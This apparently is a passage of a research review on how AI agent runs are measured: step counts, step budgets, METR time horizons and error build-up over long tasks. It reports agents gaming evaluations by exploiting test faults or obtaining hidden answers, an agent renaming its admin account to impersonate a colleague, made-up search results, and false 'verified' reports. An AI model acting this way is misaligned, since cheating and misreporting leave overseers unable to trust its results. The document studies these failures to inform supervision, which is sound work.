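A run can be long because the task was long or because the agent got stuck. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call the number of steps a task needs the required horizon and the number the agent takes the realized horizon. They point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. A benchmark that reports only the average number of steps taken cannot show whether long runs came from long tasks or stuck agents.

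Abhyankar and colleagues estimated how many actions each of the 369 OSWorld tasks requires. Two computer science students worked out the shortest sequence they could find for each task, starting where possible from the forum answer or tutorial that the task came from. They checked each other's sequences and then carried them out in OSWorld's virtual machine to confirm that the grader passed the result. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but generally not scripts, which they considered beyond a typical user.

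The students also made a second version of each sequence, grouping actions that a person could perform from the same screenshot. Spreadsheet tasks needed 13.2 actions on average but only 4.5 groups, because the cells stay where they are while someone types a formula and fills a column. Grouping shortened the browser sequences less, from 5.8 actions to 4.3 groups, because a click in a browser often brings up a new page.

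Epoch AI used these sequences in its review of OSWorld and found that most tasks need fewer than ten actions, with a median of six. One six-action task is to fill the background layer of an open image with green. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, at 104 actions, is to mark a set of multiple-choice exams and enter the scores in a spreadsheet.

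Abhyankar and colleagues then compared 16 agents with the human sequences and concluded that the best took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These figures are slightly wrong as step counts because they come from dividing an agent's success rate by an efficiency score. The best agent, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, had a success rate of 41.4% and efficiency scores of 15.6% against single actions and 9.6% against groups. In the efficiency score, each success counts as the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps, and each failure counts as zero. These values are averaged over all tasks, and the result is multiplied by 1 − *f*/*S*, where *f* is the average length of a failed run and *S* is the step budget.

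That last factor inflates the ratio by penalising slow failures. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks, always in the same number of steps as a human, and uses half its budget on average when it fails. Its efficiency score is 0.40 × 1 × 0.5, or 20%. Dividing 40% by 20% gives 2, as if the agent had taken twice as many steps as necessary, although its successful runs wasted none. The agents of 2025 certainly took too many steps, but the ratios of 2.7 and 4.3 combine waste in successful runs with time lost on failures.

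The recorded runs show waste more directly. In one, GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. Its planning model correctly proposed clicking the list of search engines, but a second model, which turns plans into screen positions, kept returning points near the browser's tabs. The agent used all 100 steps, 72 of them in ten loops. One loop, from step 23 to step 41, took 27 minutes. In GTA1's failed runs of more than 50 steps, Abhyankar and colleagues attribute 66% of the steps to such loops.

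Too little reasoning can also lengthen a run. At low effort, Gemini 3 Flash Preview repeatedly tried to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations instead of typing it. At medium effort, it took fewer steps, its time per task fell from 492 seconds to 268, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%.

A high step count sometimes has a cause outside the model. Aggarwal and colleagues found scaffold software that scrolled up when the model's command was to scroll down, and other software that silently dropped every tool call after the first. When they built a faster connection that returned screenshots within milliseconds, Astra's steps per task rose from 5.9 to 8.2 because the screenshots arrived before the programs had reacted. After opening a Save As window, for example, the agent received a screenshot without the window in it and had to request another.

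The number of steps an agent takes to complete a task can vary between runs, even when it succeeds every time. Astra cleaned up a column of movie titles correctly in all five runs, taking 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 steps. It took 7 steps when it entered formulas row by row, and 2 when it selected the whole column and filled it with one formula.

### Work done by script

An agent that can write code can sometimes finish a task in fewer steps than the human sequence. Epoch AI estimates that code can do all of the work in 15% of OSWorld's tasks and much of it in another 30%, so the comparison with human clicks is doubtful for almost half of the tasks. Marking the exams takes 104 actions by hand, but a script could read the answers and fill in the scores in a single tool call. Withholding a code tool does not reliably prevent this. Epoch AI saw agents without one download programming packages, as Claude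 Sonnet 4 did to build a spreadsheet of contact details.

Models differ in how much they rely on code. On OSWorld 2.0, code, direct requests to applications and file operations made up 78% of GPT-5.5's activity. For Opus 4.7, they made up about 37%, and actions through the visible interface made up about another 37%. This difference probably explains part of the gap in their tool calls. A supervisor has fewer steps to follow when a run is made of scripts, but a single step may change hundreds of spreadsheet cells, and the supervisor has to be able to read code to see which ones.

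### Step budgets

A step budget stops a benchmark from running a stuck agent indefinitely, but it also fails agents that are slow and still making progress. OSWorld 2.0 tested budgets of 150, 300 and 500 steps, and GPT-5.5 finished close to 14% of tasks at all three (the main results table has 13.0% at 500), probably because it seldom needed the extra steps. It averaged 95 steps even when it had 500, and it usually ended its runs by declaring the work finished too early.

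The step budget matters much more for Opus 4.7 with single actions, which averaged 318.4 steps with a limit of 500 per run. If a share *p* of its runs went past 150 steps, the average could be at most 500*p* + 150(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least (318.4 − 150)/350, or 48%. A 150-step budget would therefore have cut off about half its runs or more. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, but comparing the model with GPT-5.5 at 150 steps would still be a different test from comparing them at 500.

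Agents with the same step budget can also make different numbers of tool calls. An agent that takes one action per step can make 500 calls in 500 steps. Opus 4.8 averaged 4.7 calls per step with batching, and at that rate an agent could make more than 2,300.

A difference in scaffold can outweigh a difference in step budget. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 scored 28% on the original OSWorld with 100 steps. Three weeks later, the same model scored 34.5% with 50 steps inside the Agent S2 scaffold. Both the scaffold and the budget had changed, so the two scores alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

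Average step counts also combine runs that ended for different reasons, including application crashes, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). A low average may therefore come from efficient work or from early failures. Reporting successful runs separately, along with the share of runs that hit the budget, would remove most of this ambiguity. An employer who sets a budget also needs that share, because someone has to finish the job each time a run hits the budget.

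### What a report should state

Estimating supervision from a step count requires seven pieces of information. The right-hand column lists them for Claude Opus 4.8 with batching, using the main results on OSWorld 2.0.

| What to state | Claude Opus 4.8 with batching |
|---|---|
| Unit | One turn of observing and acting, 103 per task |
| Step budget | 500 |
| Batching | Allowed, with 481.8 tool calls per task |
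| Tools | Screenshots and Anthropic's computer-use tool |
| Tokens | About 224,000 output tokens, no figure for input |
| Cost | About $72 per task |
| Actions that changed the outside world | No figure |

A step count leaves out the figure a supervisor needs most, which is how many actions changed something outside the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, of which only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

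A supervisor who read all 98 actions would have spent most of the time on an agent doing nothing, and would have caught both mistakes by reading only those two actions. They were also the only two that restarting the agent could not undo, since the account would keep its new name and the colleague would still have the message. An agent's wrong guess does little harm while it is only in the agent's notes, because the agent can still correct it there.

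The expense claim may take hundreds of tool calls, but only submitting the form and sending emails commit the employee to anything. Approving 482 tool calls at ten seconds each would take about 80 minutes, so a person can realistically review only a few of them carefully.

The count has to include changes made inside scripts, because a single tool call can run a script that sends fifty emails. It also needs a stated rule for which changes count, since saving a draft on the agent's own machine affects nobody else, but saving it to a shared folder may. A low count does not mean a low risk, because the agent that leaked an API key on GitLab did it in a single upload.

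## Measuring task length by the time a person would need

The number of steps in a run depends on the agent and its scaffold as well as on the task. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, which is the same whichever agent attempts it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a score based on this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Published horizons have grown from minutes to days in a few years. The way METR calculates them does not support the common reading of a horizon as the length of job that people can give an agent and leave unsupervised.

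### Timing people, running agents and fitting a curve

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that METR used for most of 2026. The tasks would take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. The suite has 66 very short tasks, 157 from the HCAST collection, and five machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. A program scores each result as a pass or a fail.

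METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalyses METR's data, reports that a typical task has about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If three people took one, two and four hours, the geometric mean would be two hours, while the ordinary average would be two hours and 20 minutes.

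METR has no usable human timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. Of the 31 tasks it puts at eight hours or more, only five have measured human times.

METR first tries the model on a separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. Each agent then attempts every task in the evaluation, usually six or eight times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the runs should in theory take about a day, but that broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and checking usually make an evaluation take at least one or two weeks.

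METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the agent's predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as the logarithm of task length increases. METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each agent by finding the values that make its observed passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. Each time *t* doubles, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are divided by 2^*β*.

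Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. A family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

To find the horizon at another success rate, set *p* to that rate and solve for *t*. Rearranging gives (*t*/*h*)^*β* = 1/*p* − 1, so the horizon at success rate *p* is

*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

At 80%, 1/*p* − 1 is one quarter, and the horizon is *h*(1/4)^(1/*β*).

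### Claude Opus 4.6 at higher success rates

METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, after a correction on 3 March 2026. The fitting software had penalised large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The matching 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, calculated from an adjusted figure of 1 hour 16 minutes that METR describes as 9% higher.

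These two values determine the slope, *β*. Seventy minutes is 0.097 of 719 minutes, and (1/4)^(1/*β*) equals 0.097 when *β* is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. With this slope, the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate.

| Success rate | Human time of the task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | METR |
| 80% | 70 minutes | METR, worked back from the adjusted figure |
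| 90% | 18 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 95% | 5 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 99% | 19 seconds | Extrapolated |

On this curve, an employer who could accept one failure in 20 would give the agent only five-minute jobs. Higher reliability always means shorter tasks, but the exact values near the bottom of the table are not trustworthy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, breaks down Opus 4.6's results by task length. The model succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours, while the fitted curve predicts about 86% for a task in the middle of that range.

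The fitted curve is too low for the shortest tasks because Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy ones. A steep logistic curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the fit becomes shallower. METR tested the effect by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. With those values, the formula gives a 99% horizon of roughly four minutes instead of 19 seconds, so a few failures on very easy tasks can change that figure more than tenfold.

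METR cites this kind of sensitivity as a reason for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would also take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Broken tasks would also matter more, because if 2% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score 98% and never reach 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but their current level is unknown.

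### What the horizon does not measure

A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not the time an agent spends on it. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR, partly because they can often write code in one go and need to look up less. The horizon also doesn't show that someone can leave the agent alone for 12 hours, because METR expects as many failures as successes at the 50% horizon, and the calculation leaves out the damage a failed run could do.

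A long task must also be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. An agent that processes invoices all night is repeating a short task, so it has not shown a long time horizon.

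METR uses the times of people who are new to the project. It compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says its estimates probably overstate the time an expert would need in their everyday job. On issues from METR's own code repositories, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

For Opus 4.6, that range means that a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. A task at the 80% horizon, which takes a newcomer 70 minutes, would take a maintainer 4 to 14 minutes. The maintainer is often also the person best able to review the agent's work. If a careful review takes ten minutes, delegating that task saves at most four minutes, before counting the time spent writing the instruction. The range comes from only one organisation's repositories, and the gap between newcomers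 and maintainers should be smaller where knowing the project helps less.

Horizons also vary by type of work. The fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 a 77% chance of success on a software task that takes a person 96 minutes. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 also takes 96 minutes, yet Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, finished only 20.6% of that benchmark's tasks in its best setting. The two figures are not fully comparable, because OSWorld 2.0's tasks vary in length and the agent has to pass every checkpoint. Even so, a horizon measured on software tasks can't be used to predict how often an agent will finish a computer-use task such as an expense claim.

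METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and results that a program cannot score. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original suite.

Even within software, a model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

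### How far the estimate could be off

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, gives this interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally. METR computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The interval is wide mainly because the result depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so when a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little data to limit how far the curve extends.

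Time horizon estimates depend on which tasks are selected. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to the current 228, it re-estimated the horizons of models that had not changed. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR also used new evaluation software, which explains a relatively small part of the differences.

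The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably somewhat shorter than recorded, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This overestimate raises the 50% horizons of the strongest agents. Errors in task length also lower 80% horizons, because when METR wrongly lists a long task as short, agents' unexpected failures on it count as failures on a short task.

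METR estimated the effect of noise in the task lengths on the time horizon by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to data without noise. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, a reduction of 36%. The method is rough, since adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

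Descriptions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are also public, so a model could have seen them in training. When METR used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The fall came almost entirely from excluding the five RE-Bench problems. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in half or fewer. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. METR attributes the high scores to the model being particularly good at optimisation problems. If so, the scores are legitimate, but five tasks still account for much of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon on the full set.

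The table compares several reasonable ways of estimating Opus 4.6's horizon. Values marked "about" are worked back from percentages that METR reports.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope *β* for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
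| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

There is a good case for using one slope for all models. In METR's tests, this version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it beat the standard version on 11 of 12 measures. It gives Opus 4.6 a shorter time horizon at 50% success and a longer one at 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This suggests that an employer who split a 25-minute software job into 5-minute pieces would do little to improve a model's chance of completing each piece.

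Some adjustments raise the estimates. METR's task times leave out people who tried and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, accounted for those failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. If the people METR timed were all slower or faster than typical experts by the usual spread between individuals, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore much better established than any single agent's horizon, which is the figure a buyer needs.

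### Critics and METR's replies

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from late 2025, argues that people drew large conclusions from very few tasks. The leading agents that year had time horizons of one to four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most HCAST tasks in roughly that range involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning. Their descriptions are public, and AI companies were already training models for such work. One or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon.

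In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, and although there were only six of them, those failures lowered the whole curve.

The post also argues that the logistic curve more or less guarantees an exponential trend, because the trend can be reproduced from each model's overall accuracy and a fixed slope. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that quite different curves produce the same trend. The employee thought the trend arises because the suite's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly constant rate. An author of the original paper agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people overrate the measure.

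The reply answers the objection to the curve, but it also confirms that converting scores to hours magnifies small differences in raw score. One commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5 had roughly double the horizon. For an employer who switched from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the failure rate on tasks like METR's would fall from about 30% to 25%, rather than by half.

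*You're gonna need a bigger boat* discusses why METR doesn't pay for more long tasks. A METR researcher answered that collecting the human timings had already taken several researcher-years, and the set was still incomplete. Longer tasks are harder to build and to time people on. Most real work that takes over 16 hours is not self-contained, so a self-contained version is less realistic. Another METR researcher conceded that Opus 4.6's horizon was already too long for the suite to measure accurately.

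The post originally criticized METR for not testing agents in commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. This criticism was withdrawn after readers pointed out that METR had tested both and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. Scaffolds matter more on desktop benchmarks, where switching them has changed scores by nearly ten points.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's published estimates of the length of task their models complete in real work inside the companies. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models in September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

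Naam derived the long horizons in this comparison from models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities; METR did not measure them. Naam acknowledges that the index may not be ideal for this purpose. Some tasks inside a company may also be impossible for anyone. These problems could account for part of the gap, but METR's own warnings about its clean, well-specified tasks would lead one to expect a gap in this direction. For planning supervision, an 80% figure from an employer's own work is more useful than a horizon from METR's suite.

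### Scoring runs in which the agent cheated

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that produced three very different time horizons from one set of runs. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment, or by using a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on its standard scaffold.

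| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | No figure |

Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if the cheating runs count as failures, 67% if METR discards them and 83% if they count as successes. The horizon changes much more than these percentages, because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. If an agent appears to pass most of them, its success rate doesn't drop to 50% within the range of the data, and the horizon has to be estimated by extending the curve far beyond the longest task. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative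 long tasks, which is why the interval under that rule reaches 11,400 hours.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who needs the work done, since the task remains undone. But it may understate what the model can do, because an agent that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been available. Discarding runs with cheating can overstate the model's ability if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, because it removes tasks they would probably have failed.

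METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

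The 11.3-hour figure also depends on how much of the cheating METR caught. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspect runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. Any cheating run that these checks miss still counts as a success. More than one model has cheated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents that had cheated in apparently successful runs on long tasks.

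The amount of cheating also varies with the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task, according to METR, so an employer's agents could cheat more or less often than they did in the evaluation. A company that accepts any code that passes its tests, without checking for cheating, is using the most generous of the three rules. To apply the strictest rule, it would need people to review suspect runs, which would add to the cost of supervision.

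### Tasks beyond the old suite

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on its task suite were unreliable. In one attempt to measure longer tasks, METR and Epoch AI built a benchmark called MirrorCode. The agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, but can check its version's behaviour against the original's. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI believed would take an engineer weeks. METR staff found the tasks less representative than those in the existing suite, and agents were already solving some of them while the benchmark was being developed.

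METR published new estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the leading agent of six months ago could complete tasks about a third as long as the current leader can.

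If Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week, and its curve has the same slope as Opus 4.6's, its 80% horizon would be about four hours. The slope is an assumption, but the estimate suggests roughly how much shorter tasks must be when an employer can accept only one failure in five instead of one in two.

The update also added open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An employer who delegates work like designing an evaluation cannot rely on an automatic test to reject a bad result, and has to pay an expert in the subject to read it.

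## Estimating reliability over long runs and repeated attempts

A time horizon does not show how errors build up during a run or whether the agent would succeed again on the same task. A supervisor needs to know both, because an agent that passed a trial may still fail in daily use.

### A constant chance of error per step

The simplest model assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and that a single failed step makes the whole run fail. If the chance per step is *q*, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *q*^*n*. Agents take about 30 steps per task on the original OSWorld, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on OSWorld 2.0 when it could send only one action per step. At 99% per step, a run of 30 steps would succeed 74% of the time and a run of 318 steps only 4% of the time.

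| Success per step | 30 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 61% | 20% |
| 99.8% | 94% | 82% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 73% |

A 50% chance of finishing 318 steps requires a success rate of about 99.8% per step. An 80% chance requires about 99.93%, or a third as many errors.

Real scores are not far from this formula's predictions. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that leading agents score 79% to 83% on the original benchmark. A score of 80% over 30 steps implies 99.3% per step, and at that rate about 9% of 318-step runs would succeed. Opus 4.7 finished 13.9%. Some of the agreement is luck, since the tasks differ in more than length. The formula also treats every run as average in length, but real runs vary, and the short ones succeed often enough to raise the overall rate.

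The weakest assumption is that one error ruins the run, because an agent that opens the wrong menu can usually close it again. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and 73% of 318-step runs succeed, compared with 4% if the agent corrects none. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% without any corrections would have the same effect.

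Agents seem to do little of this repair work. *OSWORLD 2.0* categorized the activity in its runs and found that recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of it for every model. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. The models in this analysis completed at most 14% of their tasks, so there must have been many errors that they left in place.

### The half-life argument

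Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human work instead of steps. The hazard is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of work if it has not failed so far. If the hazard is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task then has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

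If a model has a half-life of *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), so its horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 59-minute half-life, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's figure of 15. The formula is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon of twelve hours implies an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. METR's figure is about 70 minutes.

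Ord saw early signs that a constant hazard does not fit the results for people. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. The graph also pooled people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard. Ord pointed out that an agent's curve could show this pattern too if some tasks are easier per minute than others.

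In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to rise or fall, and found that it fell for every model. If this were true within each task, a supervisor could watch less closely as a run went on. Ord also warned that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and that it is not possible to tell from the data which is right.

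*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves do not establish that the hazard falls. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent completes 73% of tasks that take an hour. If the hazard were constant and the same for every task, the agent would complete 8% of eight-hour tasks. It actually completes 36%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The overall curve flattens as if the agent became less likely to fail the longer it worked, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

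According to Zhao, METR's curve is equally compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard if it puts the 80% horizon at less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its curve gives no evidence that failure becomes less likely after a successful first hour.

The early steps of a long task may also be harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with arithmetic chains, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 when the same chain continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps. The largest cause for both models was the longer list of numbers in the prompt.

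The two models were small and did sums without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. If the direction does carry over, error rates measured on short tasks will understate the risk of errors on long ones. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value for step 24, errors fell back to the level of a short task. An employer could split up a long job in the same way, but someone would have to make sure that each part started from a correct result.

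### Success rates on longer tasks

Completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 fall steeply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models plotted finished any task longer than 163 minutes.

That zero is an imprecise estimate, because the 108 tasks are split across several length bands, with few in each. If a band held 12 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 10% would have a 28% chance of finishing none of them. Newer models finish a larger share of the benchmark and may complete some of its longest tasks. Task length explains only part of the failures, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also failed more than three quarters of the shortest tasks. An employer who gave them only half-hour jobs of this kind would still have to redo or repair most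 of the results.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, with three attempts at each. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average partial score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Human time therefore overstates how difficult a task is for a model when people are slow at it because there is a lot to read.

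Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Their evidence is weak. They treat tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long as the shortest ones, so the predicted success rate is the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B scored 22%, below the predicted 33%. But applying the same calculation to all ten models shows that eight did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for instance, fell from 93% to 85%, while the predicted rate was 74%.

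Their data on early failures are more informative. The share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. Accumulated errors can hardly explain these failures, since the runs ended during the first subtask. This fits Zhao's finding that a long task can be harder from the beginning.

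### Where errors enter a failed run

In a study published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs. The runs came from public collections of logs from six multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task. For each log, a separate instance of the AI model Claude read the full text and followed written rules to record where the error that led to the failure entered, how it spread and whether anything in the log contradicted it.

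In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the error that led to failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between that error and the final failure was two thirds of the run. The most common origin, in 42% of the 95 runs, was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run.

In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs nobody acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One agent, which was supposed to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

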